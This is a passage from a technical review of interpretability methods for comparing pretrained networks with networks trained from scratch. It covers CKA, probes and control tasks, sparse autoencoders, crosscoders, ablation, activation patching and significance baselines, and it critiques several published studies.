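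| Change to one network's activations | Linear CKA | Procrustes, after scaling | Stitching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder the units | Ignores it | Ignores it | Ignores it |
| Rotate or reflect the representation | Ignores it | Ignores it | Ignores it |
| Multiply everything by one constant | Ignores it | Ignores it | Ignores it |
| Stretch one direction tenfold | Detects it | Detects it | Ignores it |
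| Remove a weak feature | Barely detects it | Detects it weakly | Detects it if the other network's upper layers need that feature |

Rescaling a ReLU unit (fourth row) can leave the network's function unchanged, but CKA and Procrustes both register a difference. A low score on either can therefore reflect a different encoding of the same features.

### CKA needs a reference point

*On the Effect of Pre-training for Transformer in Different Modality* (Takagi, 2022) was an early attempt to use CKA to study pretraining. Takagi trained three Transformers to control simulated robots by learning from recorded movements: one pretrained on text, one on images, and one with random starting weights. On a one-legged hopping robot, they scored 79.5, 2.6 and 67.7 respectively.

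Takagi used CKA to compare each network before and after training. The scores were low in nearly every layer of the pretrained networks and somewhat higher in the randomly initialised one, although the pretrained networks' weights had changed less. Takagi concluded that the networks structure their representations in very different ways.

That conclusion doesn't follow from these scores alone, because each network has a different reference point. A pretrained network could change a lot and a from-scratch network only a little, yet both could end with the same representation. Finding out would require comparing the trained networks directly. Takagi's main account of the CKA analysis also omits the number of runs, so the spread between seeds is unclear.

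In *Similarity of Pre-trained and Fine-tuned Representations*, Goerttler and Obermayer (2022) pretrained small image networks on CIFAR-10 with five seeds and fine-tuned them on other tasks. They then compared the fine-tuned representations with those from the pretrained weights and from the initial random weights. The fine-tuned representations were closer to the pretrained ones when the new task was related to the original, but closer to the initial ones when the new labels were random. With random labels, fine-tuning seems to have erased some of what pretraining had added.

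Goerttler and Obermayer also found that early layers change less than later ones even in ordinary training from random weights. A high CKA in the early layers of a fine-tuned network is therefore weak evidence that pretraining made those layers useful. Goerttler and Obermayer recommend always comparing such scores with those from another set-up.

### A particle-physics study without a from-scratch baseline

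Ho, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Event Classification Model for High Energy Physics Analysis*, directly compared pretrained networks with networks trained from scratch. They pretrained a network with about 400,000 weights on 120 million simulated proton collisions and fine-tuned it to distinguish between particular kinds of collision. They also trained the same architecture from scratch on each task. The network has encoders that process the raw measurements, middle layers that combine information across particles, and a decoder that prepares the answer.

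For each task, they trained five networks per arm and averaged CKA over all 25 pairs between arms, using 1,024 collisions. They also compared each arm with the pretrained network before fine-tuning:

| Comparison | Encoders | Middle layers | Decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned and from-scratch | 0.9–1.0 | 0.2–0.5 | 0.8–1.0 on nearly all tasks |
| Pretrained before fine-tuning and from-scratch | 0.9–1.0 | 0.2–0.5 | 0.1–0.2 on some harder tasks, 0.7–0.8 on easier ones |
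| Fine-tuned and pretrained before fine-tuning | nearly 1.0 | 0.8–0.95 on most tasks | 0.4–0.9 |

Ho and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuned network reaches a similar decision through a fundamentally different computation in its middle layers. (The paper's introduction describes the opposite pattern, with similar middle layers and different outputs, but its results don't support that.)

The main analysis doesn't report CKA between two from-scratch networks, which is the baseline this conclusion needs. If two from-scratch networks also score 0.2 to 0.5 in the middle layers, pretraining isn't needed to explain the low scores between arms. If they score 0.9, pretraining probably did change those layers. The five from-scratch networks per task form ten pairs, enough to calculate this baseline. Low scores between from-scratch networks are a serious possibility, because in Neyshabur and colleagues'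 chest X-ray experiment, such networks resembled each other about as little as they resembled fine-tuned ones.

The training settings may also have contributed. Ho and colleagues trained the pretrained layers at a tenth of the from-scratch learning rate, which helps preserve what the middle layers contained at the start. The fine-tuned networks for each task also seem to come from a single pretraining run, so their agreement may reflect that run's particular solution.

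The encoders' high CKA scores need to be compared with scores from untrained networks. One encoder receives only the number of objects in the collision, and any two smooth functions of one number may have a high CKA score, even with random weights.

Ho and colleagues interpret their scores by comparing them with scores for random data plus noise. In their test, adding noise with twice the standard deviation of the data gave a CKA of 0.51. Linear CKA should give about 0.25 here, so they may have used another version. Scores between real networks are a better reference than scores on artificial noise, because real activations have a few strong directions and many weak ones.

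Kornblith and colleagues' comparison of two image datasets is a good example to follow. They trained ten networks on CIFAR-10 and ten on CIFAR-100, then measured CKA between pairs within each group, pairs across the groups, and pairs of trained and untrained networks. Early layers were similar across the two datasets, and much less similar to those of untrained networks. The within-group scores show how much similarity to expect when only the seed changes, and the scores against untrained networks show how much exists without learning.

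### Probes and control tasks

A probe can detect the weak feature that CKA misses. In the example with variances of 100 and 1, a probe for the weaker feature would succeed in network A and do no better than chance in B.

A linear probe can also succeed just because a layer has more units than there are numbers to label. GPT-2-XL's layers have 1,600 units, and Zhou and colleagues' number range has 521 numbers, so a probe can usually fit any labelling of them, even a random one. Its accuracy on the numbers it was trained on is therefore meaningless. For an embedding table, the solution is to test the probe on numbers held out of training.

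Holding out examples may not be enough in later layers, where the same number appears in many different sums. A probe could learn from 47 + 12 that 47 ends in 7, then recognise 47 in 47 + 85, even if the network has no last-digit feature. Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to measure such memorisation. Here the researcher would assign each number a fixed random digit, such as 3 for 47, and train the same kind of probe to predict it. If the probe succeeds, it can recognise individual numbers and memorise their labels.

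Suppose the probes give these kappas:

| | Last digit | Random digit (control) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| From scratch | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

The pretrained networks score 0.20 higher than the from-scratch networks on both the last digit and the control, so the gap may mean only that individual numbers are easier to recognise in the pretrained networks. Subtracting the control score corrects for this only roughly, because memorisation and a real feature can both contribute to the same right answer. It is better to report both scores and repeat the test with held-out numbers.

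Scale can also bias a probe. Researchers usually penalise large probe weights to prevent overfitting, and this penalty has more effect on a network with smaller activations, which needs larger probe weights. To avoid this bias, they can standardise the activations in both networks and choose the penalty strength separately for each. They should also run the same probe on untrained networks, since a probe can read some input features even when the network's weights are random.

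Probes usually give a more direct answer than the shape of a representation does. In Fu and colleagues' language models, for example, strong Fourier spikes could appear without a probe being able to recover the remainders.

### Sparse autoencoders and their own seeds

A probe can only test for a feature that the researcher has thought of. Sparse autoencoders search for features without labels. A sparse autoencoder converts an activation vector x into a long list of numbers z, most of them zero, and then rebuilds x from it:

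z = ReLU(Ex + b), x̂ = Dz + c.

The entries of z are called latents. Each column of D is the direction that one latent adds to the reconstruction, and the columns form a dictionary. Training reduces the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖² while keeping z sparse, either by penalising the sum of the latents (an L1 penalty) or by keeping only the k largest (TopK). Researchers then look at the inputs that activate a latent most strongly and try to describe what those inputs have in common.

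A researcher might train one autoencoder on each network and list the latents that have no counterpart in the other. Latents have to be matched by whether they respond to the same inputs rather than by their directions in D, because the two networks' activation spaces have no common axes.

A larger problem is that autoencoders learn different features even when they are trained on the same network. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on one layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. Each had 32,768 latents, and both received the same data in the same order, so only the seeds for their starting weights differed. They paired the latents one to one to maximize the average similarity, and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity between its latents was at least 0.7 in both the encoder E and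 the dictionary D.

Only 42% of the latents were shared. With nine autoencoders, about 35% of an autoencoder's latents still appeared in none of the others. In Llama 3 8B, a larger model, autoencoders with about 131,000 latents shared only 30% of them. Many of the unshared latents had clear interpretations, so not all of them were noise.

Even if the two networks were identical, comparing one autoencoder from each would leave 58% of the latents unmatched, assuming the same rate as for Pythia-160M. The researcher therefore has to train several autoencoders on each network and count how many latents go unmatched between autoencoders of the same network before comparing the two networks.

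The measured overlap also depends on the method. It was lower with larger dictionaries, higher with longer training, and higher for autoencoders with an L1 penalty than for those with TopK. Earlier studies that used L1 autoencoders and smaller dictionaries had found over 90% overlap in GPT-2.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, offer a partial solution. They estimated how likely each latent was to reappear in an independently trained autoencoder. The stable latents carried most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text, but as a group they lay in subspaces that reappeared across seeds. Different autoencoders may therefore be representing the same subspace with different sets of directions.

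A paired study could restrict its claims to latents that recur across several autoencoder seeds. This makes a false difference between the networks less likely, but it could miss a rare feature that only one network has.

### Crosscoders

A crosscoder is a dictionary trained jointly on two networks, so there is no need to match latents afterwards. It takes both networks' activations for the same input, produces one list of latents, and reconstructs each network's activations with a separate set of directions. Each latent therefore has one direction in network A, with length dA, and one in network B, with length dB. If dB is close to zero, this is usually interpreted to mean that only A has the feature.

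That interpretation can be wrong when the crosscoder uses an L1 penalty. Suppose both networks have a feature, with strength a in A and b in B. When its latent is active with a value of 1, it contributes

(a − dA)² + (b − dB)² + λ(dA + dB)

to the loss, where λ is the strength of the penalty. The lowest loss comes from dA = a − λ/2 and dB = b − λ/2, or zero if that would be negative. With a = 1, b = 0.1 and λ = 0.3, dA is 0.85 and dB is 0. The crosscoder assigns the feature to A alone, although B has it at a tenth of the strength.

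A crosscoder can also misassign strong features. If both networks have a feature, the crosscoder can represent it with one shared latent, at a penalty of λ(dA + dB), or with two latents that are active on the same inputs, one for each network, at a penalty of λdA + λdB. The penalties are equal, so training does not favor the shared latent. If the crosscoder uses two latents, a researcher would find one feature that seems unique to A and another that seems unique to B.

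Minder and colleagues identified both problems in 2025, in crosscoders trained on a language model before and after fine-tuning for chat. To address them, they used a version of TopK, which doesn't penalise the length of the directions and so doesn't shrink weak ones to zero. It also limits how many latents can be active, which favours one shared latent over two separate ones because it uses less of the limit.

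Two further checks suit a pretraining study. The first is to train a crosscoder on two networks from the same arm. The number of latents it assigns to only one network gives a baseline for how many to expect from differences between runs and errors in the method. The second is to take each feature that seems exclusive to one network and train a probe for it on the other network's activations, using the inputs that activate its latent as positive examples. If the probe succeeds, the feature isn't exclusive.

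### When random networks score as well as trained ones

Researchers often judge autoencoders by how well they rebuild the activations and how easily their latents can be explained. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether such scores depend on training at all. They used Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, and trained autoencoders on the layers of five versions of each:

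| Version | Embedding table | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Re-randomised, including embeddings | Random, scale-matched | Random, scale-matched |
| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | Trained | Random, scale-matched |
| Step 0 | As it was before training | As they were before training |
| Noise control | A new random vector each time a token appears | Trained |

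For each of 100 latents sampled from each autoencoder, a large language model read examples of text that activated the latent and wrote an explanation of it. The model then received further examples with some tokens marked, and used the explanation to judge whether the marked tokens were the ones that activated the latent. The score is an AUC, so random guessing gives 50%.

In many settings, the random versions scored about as well as the trained model, while the noise control was near chance. The gap between the trained and random versions was wider in the smallest model and narrower in the largest. Measures of how well the autoencoders rebuilt the activations showed broadly the same pattern. The scale-matched versions were often closer to the trained model than the step-0 version was, perhaps because training changes the size of the weights. This is another reason to include a scale-matched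 network.

The explanations can be accurate without reflecting anything the network learned. One latent in a step-0 model responded to the word "trainers" and another to "papers". A random network gives each token a consistent vector, and its layers carry that vector forward, so an autoencoder can find latents for individual words. Heap and colleagues also used toy models to show that random layers can preserve, and perhaps strengthen, the sparse structure of their inputs. They leave open which effect explains their main result.

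Heap and colleagues did find a difference between the trained and random models when they measured the entropy of each latent's activation across tokens. Jiang and colleagues applied the same measure of spread to attention. A latent that responds to one word has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight has an entropy of about 2.1. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as expected if those layers contain more abstract features. In the random models, it tended to stay lower and didn't show this rise.

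The distinctive latents in the trained model had both high entropy and a good explanation score. High entropy alone isn't enough, because latents in the noise control also had high entropy, but no explanation fitted them.

Heap and colleagues repeated parts of the experiment with ten times as much data and with other dictionary sizes, and the pattern held. They measured the variation between seeds only for the smallest model, and all the results come from one family of models and one collection of text. Earlier work had found clearer differences in single-layer language models and in networks trained on chess. Even so, Heap and colleagues' result rules out using average explanation scores as evidence that an arm has learned features. For example, the pretrained arm's latents might score 80% and the from-scratch arm's 78%, while a random network's score 77%. The result doesn't show that autoencoders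 find nothing real in trained models, as Heap and colleagues say themselves.

### Choosing a measure for each claim

The right measure depends on whether the claim is about whether a feature is present or how it is encoded. A claim about mechanism also needs interventions, because every measure here except stitching leaves the networks' computations unchanged. Stitching tests only whether one network can use the other's activations.

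| Claim | Measure | Same-arm baseline | Untrained baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| One arm has a named feature that the other lacks | Probe with a control task, at every layer | Spread of probe scores between runs in each arm | The same probe on random networks |
| One arm has a feature that nobody named in advance | TopK crosscoder with several dictionary seeds, then a probe for each candidate | Crosscoders trained on two runs from one arm | Latents found in random networks |
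| The arms encode their features differently | Procrustes and CKA, for every pair of layers | Scores between runs in each arm | Scores between trained and random networks |
| One arm's lower layers supply what the other's upper layers need | Stitching in both directions | Stitching between runs in each arm | Stitching from the lower layers of a random network |

The random networks should include ordinary and scale-matched ones. For the pretrained arm, the network before fine-tuning is another baseline. If a probe's kappa for the last digit rises from 0.10 to 0.90 during fine-tuning, the network developed most of the feature then, although the pretrained weights may have made that easier.

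## How can a difference in features be shown to affect what the network computes?

If a probe can distinguish odd numbers from even ones in the pretrained networks but not in the from-scratch ones, the two groups differ in a feature that may have no effect on their answers. For example, a layer could have two units, u and v, where u is 1 for even numbers and 0 for odd ones, and v stores the number itself. If the later layers use only v, a probe on u can classify every number correctly, even though changing u does not affect the output.

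Pretraining can leave such unused features behind. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied a case where they knew what the old features were. They pretrained a small Transformer to count certain letters in a string, mostly the letter a, and then fine-tuned it to count only the letter b. In most settings, a probe could still read the number of a's about as well as before fine-tuning, though the network no longer gave that number as its answer.

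The fine-tuned networks sometimes still used the old count of a's. In some of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more b than a, so a network could count b's by counting a's and adding 1. Jain and colleagues removed just 5 to 15 neurons from networks fine-tuned on such data at a low learning rate. Accuracy at counting a's recovered, and accuracy at counting b's fell. Those neurons had apparently been converting the old count into the new answer. In data without this pattern, the number of a's doesn't help predict the number of b's, so a probe that detects the count of a's is probably reading a leftover that the network no longer uses. Because the probe can be equally accurate in both cases, only an intervention can distinguish them.

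### Ablation, and what replaces the removed activity

A researcher can ablate part of a network, such as a neuron, an attention head or a set of directions, by overwriting its activations. The replacement can be zero, the part's average activation over many inputs, or its activation on another input chosen at random.

The value used to replace a feature can change the result. Suppose a network answers "yes" when u + v is above 12, where u stays between 9.9 and 10.1 and v ranges from 0 to 5. Setting u to zero makes every answer "no", so u looks essential. Setting u to its average of 10 changes almost no answers, because u hardly varies between inputs. Zero ablation removes this variation too, but it also removes the constant that the rest of the network depends on.

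For a feature that occupies several directions, the average version is

x′ = x − VVᵀ(x − μ),

where x is the activation vector, μ is its average and the columns of V are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the feature. Every input ends up with the same value along those directions and keeps its own values along all the others.

Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense*, used this formula to study how image networks represent quantities. They gave pictures of up to 30 black and white dots to ImageNet-pretrained and untrained versions of twelve network architectures. They trained a linear decoder to read the number of dots from the activations, then removed the directions that encode the proportion of white dots and measured how much the decoder's error rose. In AlexNet, the error rose by 3.22 dots in the untrained networks and by 1.97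 in the pretrained ones. They concluded that pretraining separates the number of dots from the proportion of white dots, so that a decoder can read one without relying on the other.

As a control, they removed the same number of random directions, to test whether removing any two directions would do the same damage. This control is easy to pass, because the AlexNet layer has 43,264 units. Two random directions hold on average less than 0.005% of the variance, so removing them changes almost nothing. A stricter control also matches the variance, by drawing random combinations of the layer's strongest directions until they hold about as much variance as the feature does.

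Measuring the damage from an ablation also requires a decoder that works before the ablation. In seven of the twelve untrained architectures, the decoder for the number of dots did worse than always guessing the median, and in one of them the measured damage was exactly zero. Cho and colleagues rightly treat such values as uninterpretable. Pretraining reduced the damage in four of the five remaining architectures. In the opposite test, where they removed the number directions and decoded the proportion, pretraining reduced the damage in only four of the ten architectures with usable decoders. The evidence for separation is therefore stronger in the first test than in the second.

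The study doesn't show that the networks use either quantity, because the damage is to a decoder that the researchers fitted, not to the network's own output. Its baseline is also an untrained network, not one trained from scratch on the same task. But the method carries over if the researcher measures task accuracy instead. Suppose ablation lowers accuracy by these amounts, in percentage points:

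| | Feature removed | Matched random directions removed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 40 | 5 | 35 |
| From scratch | 30 | 28 | 2 |

In this invented example, only the pretrained networks depend on the feature in particular. Both arms lose accuracy when the researcher removes the feature (first column), but the from-scratch networks are fragile and lose almost as much when the researcher removes random directions.

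### When other components make up for the loss

A small ablation effect can be misleading too. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes language models in which later layers partly compensated after one attention layer was ablated. The effect of an ablation therefore doesn't fully reflect what the component does in the intact network.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured this compensation for single attention heads in Pythia-1B, over a million tokens of text. It compared a head's direct contribution to a token's score with the change in that score when the head is ablated. If a head adds 2.0 to the score and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.5, the rest of the network has made up the other 1.5. The network compensated for many heads in later layers, but incompletely, so ablating them still had a small, noticeable effect.

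Some apparent compensation may come from heads that were already active before the ablation, rather than from backup components. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that intact models contain heads that lower the right answer's score in response to heads that raise it. Suppose one head adds 3 to the score and another responds by subtracting 2. Ablating the first head also stops the second from subtracting, so the score falls by 1 instead of 3, even though no backup component has become active.

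In a paired study, the network whose other components compensate more for an ablation will seem to rely less on the feature, even if both networks use it equally when intact. Researchers can address this by ablating components in groups. If two heads supply the same information, removing either may lower accuracy by 1 point, while removing both lowers it by 60. In the 2024 addition experiment, filtering short-period waves out of attention and the MLPs together did far more damage than the sum of the damage from filtering each alone. A researcher can remove the feature at every layer after the one where it forms, or ablate the main components first and then test the others again. Any component whose ablation now does much more damage than before is a likely backup.

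### Activation patching within one network

Ablation shows that a network depends on a component, but not what information the component carries. Activation patching can show this. The researcher saves some of the network's activations on one input and copies them into a run on a different input.

Suppose a researcher wants to test whether certain directions carry the last digit of the first operand. The network answers 108 for 15 + 93. The researcher runs 17 + 93, saves the activations along those directions, and patches them into the run on 15 + 93. If the network gets the last digit from these directions, the answer should end in 0. If the answer stays at 108, the network either does not use these directions or has the same information elsewhere. If it changes to an unrelated number, such as 73, the patch has probably disrupted the network. A patch from 25 + 93, which has the same last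 digit in the first operand, should change nothing.

A wrong answer that the researcher predicted is much better evidence than a fall in accuracy, because many changes to a network will lower its accuracy but few will make it give that particular answer.

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, used patching to study how the language model Llama-7B keeps track of objects. The model reads a text describing which object is in each of seven boxes and is then asked what one of them contains. They traced the behaviour to 72 attention heads in four groups, and tested whether each group carries information about the object, the box's label, or the object's position in the text.

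A simplified version of the test uses one text that asks about the third box and another that asks about the first. The researcher copies a group's activations from the second run into the first. If the group carries the object, the network should name the first object of the second text. If the group carries a position, the network should name the first object of the first text. In Llama-7B, two groups mainly carried position, and another used that position to retrieve the object.

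To compare a pretrained and a from-scratch network, the researcher can run the same patching experiment in each. This doesn't require matching units between the networks, because the prediction concerns only inputs and answers. If patching the last digit changes the answer as predicted in 90% of pairs in one network and 5% in the other, the networks differ in how they use the last digit at that layer. The second network may use the digit at a different layer, so several layers are worth patching.

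### Patching between networks

Activations can also go from one network into another. Prakash and colleagues did this with Llama-7B and networks fine-tuned from it. They first kept only the 72 heads they had found in Llama-7B active in each network, and replaced the output of all the other heads with its average:

| Network | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy, all heads | Accuracy, the 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
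| Llama-7B | nothing further | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% |

The same heads recovered at least 88% of each network's accuracy. Random sets of heads of the same size scored about zero, but this is a weak baseline because most random sets would leave a network unable to do anything. Heads that matter for another task would make a better one. When Prakash and colleagues repeated the search in the two networks fine-tuned on arithmetic, they found larger circuits of 175 heads that roughly contained the original one. Fine-tuning had added components that did the same jobs as the old ones.

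They then gave Llama-7B and a fine-tuned network the same text and copied the output of selected heads from the fine-tuned network into Llama-7B. Copying the output of the heads that fetch the object raised Llama-7B's accuracy to that of the fine-tuned network. But fine-tuning may not have changed those heads much. Their output depends on earlier layers, so copying it also copies any improvement made there. Copying the heads' weights instead of their output would test the heads themselves.

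Copying activations directly between a parent network and its fine-tuned version makes sense because the two share coordinates. Fine-tuning starts from the parent's weights and often changes them only a little, so a direction that encodes position in the parent usually still does so afterwards. Researchers should check this assumption, especially after fine-tuning at a high learning rate. One check is to copy a whole layer's activations from the fine-tuned network into the parent. If the parent's later layers can still do the task, the coordinates are compatible at that layer.

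A from-scratch network doesn't share the pretrained network's coordinates, so copying its activations into the pretrained network can produce nonsense even if both have the same features. A failed patch between unrelated networks is therefore not evidence that they compute differently.

The researcher could first learn an alignment, a matrix A that minimises

Σ ‖A·xS − xP‖²

over a set of inputs, where xS and xP are the two networks' activations for the same input. The trouble is that A can add information of its own. GPT-2-XL has enough units for a probe to fit almost any labelling of the 521 numbers in the 2024 addition task. For the same reason, A can usually turn the from-scratch network's activations for those numbers into any 521 vectors, including ones with Fourier waves. The pretrained network might then add correctly using waves that the alignment supplied, and the from-scratch network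 would get the credit.

Several precautions reduce this risk. The researcher can restrict A to rotations, reflections and one overall change of scale, which can't make a weak feature stronger relative to the others. The patching test should use different inputs from those used to fit A. Fitting A to match activations is also safer than training it to improve task accuracy, as model stitching does. The researcher should also repeat the alignment with an untrained network in place of the from-scratch one, the same baseline used for stitching.

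### Mechanisms that outlast further training

The Llama results suggest that fine-tuning often keeps the pretrained model's mechanism. Jain and colleagues tested this by training networks back towards an earlier behaviour. They pretrained language models on short children's stories, some with plot twists, and then fine-tuned them to stop writing twists. After one version of this fine-tuning, 12% of the model's stories had twists. Training it for 30 steps on stories with twists raised this to 56%. A model that had seen no twists in pretraining also started at 12%, but reached only 31% after the same 30 steps.

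Nearly all the reported percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests each is based on about 16 stories, so the individual figures are rough. The training loss showed the same pattern, falling much faster in the models that had once written twists. Fast relearning is a sign that something useful survived, but it doesn't show what that was.

Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, looked for components that survived from one stage of training to the next. They trained a language model with 160 million weights on strings of brackets that had to match but could cross, as in "([)]", and then on about 665 million tokens of ordinary text. After the bracket stage, they searched for the half of the attention heads that best preserved the model's performance on brackets. After the text stage, they kept only those heads and replaced each other head's output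 with that head's average output.

The selected heads predicted text and judged grammar better than random halves of the heads (p well below 0.001) and better than the discarded half. So heads that mattered for brackets still mattered after much longer training on text. The selected heads didn't perform as well as the whole network, so other heads contribute too.

Some head positions might be important in any network of this architecture, however it was trained. The selected heads would then outperform random ones even without bracket training. Applying the same selection to a network trained only on text would test this, particularly if both networks started from the same random weights. It would also help to choose the random heads from the same layers as the selected ones.

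A clear result of this kind may not explain the whole benefit of pretraining. Bracket training improved the model's judgements about word forms as well as sentence structure. But when Hu and colleagues kept only the selected heads, performance fell much more on word forms than on syntax and meaning. The heads responsible for the improvement on word forms therefore seem to be mostly outside the set carried over from bracket training.

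### Later heads or the first layer

In *Fine-tuned network relies on generic representation to solve unseen cognitive task*, Lin (2024) applied ablation to both a pretrained and a from-scratch network. In the task, which comes from neuroscience, an animal watches coloured, moving dots, and a cue tells it whether to respond to their motion or colour. Lin turned each trial into text for the 12-layer version of GPT-2.

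A trial might give motion values of 0.4 for left and 0.6 for right, and colour values of 0.75 for green and 0.25 for red. Green stands for left and red for right. The correct response is "Choose right" if the cue is motion, because 0.6 is larger than 0.4, and "Choose left" if the cue is colour. The network has to retain the cue, find the two relevant numbers and compare them.

Lin fine-tuned pretrained GPT-2 on between 100 and 10,000 trials and tested it on 2,000. The same architecture trained from random weights needed ten times as many examples to reach the same accuracy. Lin then set the attention weights of one head at a time to zero. In the fine-tuned network, accuracy fell most when the zeroed head was in a later layer, and these heads included one each in layers 5, 8, 9 and 11. They also mattered in networks fine-tuned with other settings. In the from-scratch network, accuracy fell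 sharply only when the zeroed head was in the first layer.

The attention patterns also differed. The first-layer heads in the from-scratch network attended to the numbers in the prompt, which looks specific to the task. The important heads in the fine-tuned network had no obvious connection to the task. Lin hypothesizes that these heads do general language processing and that they learned to do this in pretraining.

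Lin also trained a classifier to predict from each head's output whether the network would respond left, right or with something invalid. In the fine-tuned network, the later layers gave the best predictions. In the from-scratch network, the first layer gave worse predictions than the others, although ablating it did the most damage. The network depends on the first layer even though the response isn't yet easy to read there, which is the reverse of a readable feature that goes unused. Lin suggests that the first layer extracts the numbers and later layers compare them.

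If later layers make the comparison, as suggested, the from-scratch network relies on them too, but several heads may contribute to it so that no single one is essential. It is therefore safer to conclude from the ablations only that some later heads were individually essential in the fine-tuned network and none were in the from-scratch one.

The method leaves other explanations open. Zeroing a head removes its constant contribution along with its information. A network may also fail after ablation because it can no longer write "Choose left" or "Choose right", since Lin's accuracy measure counts an invalid response as wrong. If the fine-tuned network mostly fails in that way, its later heads may be needed to produce the response rather than to make the decision. Lin describes much of the evidence as qualitative, says that the from-scratch mechanism needs further investigation, and notes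 that the study covers only one task.

A stronger version would train at least five networks per arm and use average or random-input replacement. It would count invalid responses separately from wrong choices, and compare each important head with randomly chosen heads in the same layer. It would also ablate later heads in groups. To compare runs, each one needs a single number, such as the average layer weighted by damage,

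L = Σ ℓ·dℓ / Σ dℓ,

where dℓ is the loss of accuracy from ablating layer ℓ. A network that loses 30 points at layer 8, 10 points at layer 4 and nothing elsewhere has L = 7. A permutation test can then compare the values of L from the two arms.

Patching would show what the heads do. In the example trial, patching the cue from a colour trial into a motion trial should switch the response from right to left. Patching in the motion numbers should switch it only if the new numbers favour left. A shuffled-weight arm would help show whether the later heads matter because of what they learned in pretraining. The result would still apply only to one GPT-2 checkpoint, because all the fine-tuned networks come from that release.

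### When do two networks use the same mechanism?

The pretrained and from-scratch networks could share a mechanism even if ablation and patching support a different explanation for each, because more than one explanation can fit the same network.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, used interchange interventions, a form of patching, to test candidate algorithms in networks small enough to check every possibility. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed whether exactly one of two inputs is 1. In an interchange intervention, the researcher replaces an intermediate value in the algorithm with the value it has for another input, makes the matching change in the network, and checks whether both give the same output. An algorithm that agrees with the network in every case gets a perfect score.

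They tried only two algorithms on this network, and both got perfect scores, each at several different places. They also found many parts of the network that exactly reproduced its behaviour on their own, and several consistent ways to interpret the units in each part.

The researcher should test every candidate algorithm on both networks. Fitting one algorithm to the pretrained network and another to the from-scratch network is not enough to report two mechanisms, because each algorithm might also fit the other network. The researcher can claim a difference only if an algorithm passes in one network and fails in the other, after an equally thorough search of both for places where it might fit.

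The problem may be less severe in larger tasks. A task with two binary inputs has only four possible input combinations, so few interventions can rule explanations out. Addition with operands up to 260 has tens of thousands, so an incorrect algorithm has many more chances to fail. But larger networks also have many more places where an algorithm could fit by accident, and nobody can search them exhaustively.

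Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, try to compare mechanisms without describing them first. They treat two explanations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To test this, they make variants of each network by changing components that don't affect its behaviour on the task. In each round, they check whether a variant of network A is closer in its representations to another variant of A than to a variant of B, and do the same starting from B. If s is the number of times a variant is closer to its own kind over n rounds, their score is

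congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|.

If the networks are indistinguishable, each comparison is equally likely to go either way, so s is about n and the score is near 1. If variants are always closer to their own kind, s is 2n and the score is 0. If they are closer to their own kind in 18 comparisons over 10 rounds, the score is 0.2.

Sun and Toneva tested the score on Transformers they had programmed by hand to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the six programs sorted the list and two counted. Networks that ran the same program had high scores. The average score was 0.43 for pairs of different sorting programs and 0.01 for pairs of a sorting and a counting program. Whether a score of 0.43 indicates the same mechanism depends on whether "sorts the list" is a detailed enough description.

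Sun and Toneva also compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Earlier studies had found different circuits in the two families. Average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. Two of the Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva could not fully explain why.

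This kind of test would suit a paired study, but it has two weaknesses. To make the variants, the researcher must already know which components don't matter for the task, and an ablation study that overlooked backup components would misjudge this. The score also depends on how similar the representations are. Two from-scratch networks with different seeds could implement the same algorithm in dissimilar representations and get a low score, so congruity, like CKA, needs a baseline from networks in the same arm.

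## Which results would confirm or refute the claim?

The claim that initialisation shapes features can't be refuted as it stands. Two trained networks never have exactly the same weights, so a precise enough measure will always find some difference between them. A researcher who finds no difference in one layer can try other layers, features and measures. Twelve layers, five features and three measures make 180 comparisons. Even if pretraining has no effect, about nine will be significant at the 5% level.

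The claim is also too broad, because random weights are an initialisation too. From-scratch networks with different seeds often learn different features, so the claim can be true even without a pretrained network. Biderman and colleagues point out that researchers who study a phenomenon across seeds implicitly treat seed-specific details as noise. A claim about pretraining has to do so explicitly, by stating that the pretrained and from-scratch networks differ by more than the variation between seeds can explain.

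### A dead salmon and a random network

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis tested many places in its brain without correcting for the number of tests, so it found some where the signal seemed to predict the emotions involved. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem. The paper ran a copy of BERT with random weights on 300 sentences from film reviews. Some of the network's activations correlated significantly with whether the review was positive, again with no correction for the number of tests.

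Correcting for multiple tests would remove that result, but there is a harder case. The paper also trained sentiment probes on every layer of the real, pretrained BERT. All the layers beat guessing by a wide margin, yet none was statistically distinguishable from 100 copies of BERT with random weights. The test behind this is simple. If r of K random copies score at least as high as the real network, then

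p = (1 + r) / (K + 1).

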